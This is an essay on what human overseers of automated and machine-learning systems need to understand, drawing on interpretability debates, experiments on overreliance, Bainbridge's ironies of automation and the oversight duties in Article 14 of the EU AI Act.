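The builder of the grey-box version can answer what-if questions by hand. With an eccentricity of 0.096, the distance of Mars from the Sun varies between 0.904 and 1.096 times its average. By the rule of equal areas, the planet's angular speed around the Sun varies with the inverse square of that distance, so it is (1.096/0.904)², or about 1.47, times as high at the nearest point as at the farthest. If the eccentricity were zero, the orbit would be a circle and the speed would be constant. Being able to work this out meets the requirements of Woodward, Hills and de Regt for that one question. The curves of the black-box version have no eccentricity parameter, so its builder cannot answer the question this way.

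The grey-box version also has limits. It contains no masses or forces, so its builder could not use it to work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Freeborn also wrote Kepler's conclusion into the model, so much of the credit for the ellipse belongs to Kepler. Freeborn acknowledges this, but points out that Kepler too searched only among curves he found plausible.

The table's last row shows why a grey-box model does not by itself give an overseer understanding. The model contains an explanation that a person could learn, but the official still has to learn it. If nobody teaches them, they are no better off with an ellipse than with two unexplained curves.

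Chen and colleagues allow that the overseer and the model together could instead count as a fourth bearer of understanding. An overseer who can run a network on any input can use it to answer many what-if questions. Beisbart replies that any understanding then belongs to the pair, not to the person. This distinction matters when the overseer's job is to check the model. If the network has learned that heating cools a room, an overseer who relies on it for every what-if answer will get this wrong answer too, and will have nothing of their own to compare it with.

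## What human overseers need to know, and what experiments with people show

How much an overseer needs to know independently of the model depends on the task. Overseers of automatic systems have to notice abnormal behaviour, decide whether to intervene and choose how. Sometimes they also have to judge whether the system is pursuing the right goal. An alarm may be enough for noticing abnormal behaviour, but it cannot show that the goal is wrong.

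### Four tasks

Suppose a controller holds a tank's level at 4, which normally takes an inflow of 2. One day the controller is commanding an inflow of 2.4 from the pump, and the level is still 4.

The overseer needs only an alarm on the requested inflow, with a limit set from past records, to notice this. Somebody had to know that feedback would keep the level steady and that they should therefore monitor the inflow, but that person could be the engineer who designed the alarm.

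Overseers can also use track records to decide whether to intervene. Suppose a fault is present in one hour out of 1,000, and the alarm sounds in 90 per cent of faulty hours and 1 per cent of healthy ones. In 1,000 hours, the alarm will sound correctly about 0.9 times and falsely about 10 times, so about one alarm in 12 is genuine. If stopping the plant costs 1,000 euros and ignoring a fault costs 50,000, ignoring an alarm costs about 4,100 euros on average, and the overseer should stop the plant. The overseer can work this out without knowing how the tank works. But the rates come from past operation, and after a change of pump or product nobody knows whether they still hold.

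Choosing the intervention is harder. If the tank is leaking, the extra water is going onto the floor, and the overseer should stop the pump. If the pump has worn and delivers only five sixths of the requested flow, the tank is receiving its usual inflow of 2, and stopping the pump would drain it needlessly. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) says that operators make such choices using knowledge of which variables affect which, past trends, and experience of the particular plant. For a familiar fault, a written procedure can replace much of this knowledge. However, procedures cannot cover every possibility, so managers rely on operators to fill the gaps (Bainbridge, *Ironies of Automation*, 1983), which is difficult for an operator who knows nothing about the mechanism.

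Judging the goal takes a different kind of knowledge, because the overseer has to know what the water is for. If the tank supplies a town's fire hydrants and the town has doubled in size, the right level may now be 6. A controller could have held the level at 4 perfectly for ten years, and a physical model could predict that level accurately, but neither would show that it was too low. The physics would then help the overseer work out what the higher level requires, such as an inflow of about 2.45.

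### The dispute over high-stakes decisions

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that designers should build models that people can interpret for such decisions, instead of building a black box and explaining it afterwards. She warns that the explanations may perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. A simple explanation can give the same answer as the black box for different reasons, so an overseer who finds those reasons sensible may approve a decision that the black box made on other grounds.

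*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar case based on the consequences of errors. A badly chosen online advertisement hardly matters, but even one missed case may be too many in a high-stakes decision. Its example is the California wildfires of 2018, when Google replaced the official air quality index with a company's proprietary model. The paper expresses doubt that such decisions ever require a black box, and recommends always aiming for a readable model that is just as accurate. "Black box" here means a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret, whether or not it contains any physics.

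The philosopher Alex John London argues that a general demand for readable models is a mistake in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium, they are still uncertain why it steadies mood. Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer because in theory this made the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If a readable model is less accurate, using it harms patients. For example, if it finds 90 of 100 people with a disease and a less readable model finds 95, choosing the readable one means five more missed diagnoses.

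London would restrict even an accurate medical model to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, compare it with existing care in trials, and keep auditing it as conditions change. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers know the causes well enough to calculate how a bridge will behave under load. His argument is therefore weaker for a machine with a good grey-box model than for one that nobody can describe in equations.

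Test results may not hold when conditions leave the tested range. If a machine has run for 3,000 hours without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 hours, but only under similar conditions.

In medicine, using a model can change the conditions it learned from. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, and it arose because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Suppose 5 per cent of them die with intensive care and 20 per cent without it, compared with 10 per cent of patients without asthma. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would start with the asthma patients, and their death rate would quadruple.

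London replies that the prediction was correct for patients under standard care, and that nobody had validated it for deciding who needs care. His rule would have prevented the mistake, but anyone applying it has to realise that the figures depended on intensive care. That requires knowing how hospitals treat asthma, though not knowing a network's weights.

The rule works best where people can run a trial of the actual task. In the simulated buildings described earlier, a test of control showed that the model with the best predictions was poor for planning, without anyone having to look inside the network. Overseers have no such trial for a fault that has never occurred before, so they can only reason from a mechanism that may still hold, and they risk having the mechanism wrong, as in the breast cancer case.

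Other philosophers reply to London that a diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it. Suppose a black box finds 95 of 100 ill patients and a readable model finds 90. If doctors act on 80 per cent of the black box's correct warnings and 95 per cent of the readable model's, they treat 76 patients with the black box and about 86 with the readable model. This reply depends on people making better use of readable models, which researchers can test.

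### Readable models and large errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a linear formula to help them estimate the selling prices of New York apartments. Some saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. In three of the experiments, the formula used either two features of an apartment or eight. All versions gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the presentation.

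The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, participants looked at an apartment, guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. They saw ten ordinary apartments and then two odd ones. The second odd one was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula did not account for how unusual that combination was, so the apartment's predicted price was $700,000 higher than it would have been with one bathroom.

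People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who used the eight-feature formula without seeing it. Following the model more closely would have helped, because the model alone was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected the model's inflated price less than people who could not.

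| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Correction of the large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Worse with a visible formula |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse with a visible formula |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse with a visible formula, but no significant difference with the warning |

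The researchers offer two explanations. The numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the odd layout, or people who had just guessed the model's inflated price correctly may have stayed close to their own guess. The effect of the warning fits the first explanation. The second cannot fully explain the harm, because the visible formula still did harm without a warning in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the model's prediction.

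The other odd apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people given any version of the model, even one whose workings were hidden, estimated the apartment's price less accurately than people given no model.

These experiments test readability rather than knowledge of a mechanism, because a price formula contains no mechanism. The participants were members of the public who earned $1 to $2.50 for the task. They judged one apartment after another, whereas a plant operator watches one system change over time.

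The visible formula did help the researchers. They saw how much it added for a bathroom and knew at once which apartments it would misprice. They were looking for failures and had time to study the formula, while the participants had to estimate prices. This supports Rudin's case for readable models when somebody will audit them in advance, but not the assumption that showing the model to the person making each decision will help them catch its errors.

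### Advice from AI assistants

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) had people answer 122 questions on which a newer AI system had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers made people considerably more accurate when the AI was right, but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. This difference did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

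In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged facts with the help of an AI assistant. Some forms of help were the most useful when the assistant was right and the most harmful when it was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall. Another form raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on the cases that the assistant got right. On the cases it got wrong, accuracy was 64.0 per cent with help and 61.5 per cent without. That difference was not significant, so there is no clear sign that this form of help made people better at catching the assistant's mistakes.

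*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two main ways designers try to reduce overreliance. They get people to weigh the evidence themselves, or they help people judge how reliable the system is. Estimating a price before seeing the model and answering part of a question without the AI's answer are both examples of the first approach. In both cases, people had to form their own view, which they could then compare with the machine's.

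The content of an explanation may matter as well. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI was unreliable. This comes closer than anything in the apartment experiments to showing that explaining a mechanism helps. But a false mechanism can evidently persuade people too. In the same research, a wrong picture and a wrong text were especially misleading when they supported each other, while people became more suspicious when the two conflicted.

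### Operators of plants and aircraft

Few experiments seem to have given plant operators or drivers a physical model and counted the errors they caught. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) comes close in its setting, a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mainly chemical engineering students, were split into four groups of 23. One group had no system for sorting out which alarms mattered, and the group with the most support also had an AI that helped with decisions. The groups differed in how much guidance they had, not in whether they could see a physical model.

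Bainbridge reviews several older experiments on aircraft and similar systems. In one, performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people did better by hand when controlling one quantity, but better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. In a third, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling those conditions. They planned more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think.

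### The ironies of automation

The operators in those experiments were at least practised. Bainbridge mainly argues that automation removes this practice. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. This is the hardest part of the job, and the operator now has to do it without the practice that routine work used to provide.

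Operators' manual skills are the first to decline when they go unused. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched the process for several years may control it like a beginner. This makes faults harder to diagnose, because the operator can't tell whether a fault or clumsy control is causing the swings.

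Operators lose their knowledge of the process in the same way. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and that they acquire this kind of knowledge by acting on the process and seeing the results. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. The first operators of an automated plant may manage well because they once ran it by hand, but their successors will never have done so. Manual operators also used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone who has to take over suddenly will not have.

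Watching is no easier, because people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't help, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, but it is then unclear who would notice that an alarm had failed.

A good controller can also hide a fault until it is too late to correct. Suppose the pump in the tank example can deliver at most 3, and a leak slowly grows. The outlet takes 2, so the controller can hold the level at 4 until the leak exceeds 1. If the leak reaches 1.5, the level falls to 2.25. An operator who watched only the level would see no change until the pump was already at its maximum.

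Bainbridge calls it impossible for a human monitor to check each of the computer's decisions as it is made, because the company installed the computer to make them better and faster than people do. If the operator has to follow the computer's reasoning, the computer must use methods and a pace that a person can follow, even when these are less efficient. Readable models sometimes sacrifice accuracy for the same reason.

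Her remedies include a period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, regular practice on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. The most reliable plants may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual control.

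She adds a doubt that applies to readable models as well. People remember information better the more they have had to think about its meaning, so an operator may learn less about the plant from a display that is easy to read than from a harder one. She conjectured this from research on memory and had no experiment on operators to support it.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for the AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

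- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it, including for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- "correctly interpret" that output
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

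The first item concerns understanding the AI system, and the article does not mention the plant the system may be running. An overseer who knew the system's tested range and usual errors might satisfy the wording without knowing how a leak differs from a worn pump. However, the same item includes addressing anomalies, which on a plant can require that knowledge. No item explicitly covers judging the goal, although the right to disregard an output leaves room for it. Pressing a stop button also does not always produce a safe halt. Bainbridge notes that the crew of an aircraft in the air must stabilise it and cannot simply shut it down.

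The article directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists accuracy, robustness and risk management among those requirements. Overseers are therefore needed partly to deal with failures that earlier testing missed, where a good track record helps least.

These duties do not apply yet. Under the amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission must add corresponding requirements for AI in machinery to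 the separate machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Providers that follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared. It covers quality management, so there is still no harmonised standard for showing that an overseer understands a system.

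Even if a provider supplies a physical model and shows every equation, the overseer might be unable to use it when something goes wrong. In the apartment experiments, the people who could best predict the formula's output were no better at seeing where it failed. To find out whether an operator understands the tank, an employer would have to turn off the model and ask what happens to the level if the pump stops, or how to tell a leak from a worn pump. The employer would also have to repeat such questions from time to time, because an operator who rarely needs the answers will probably forget them.
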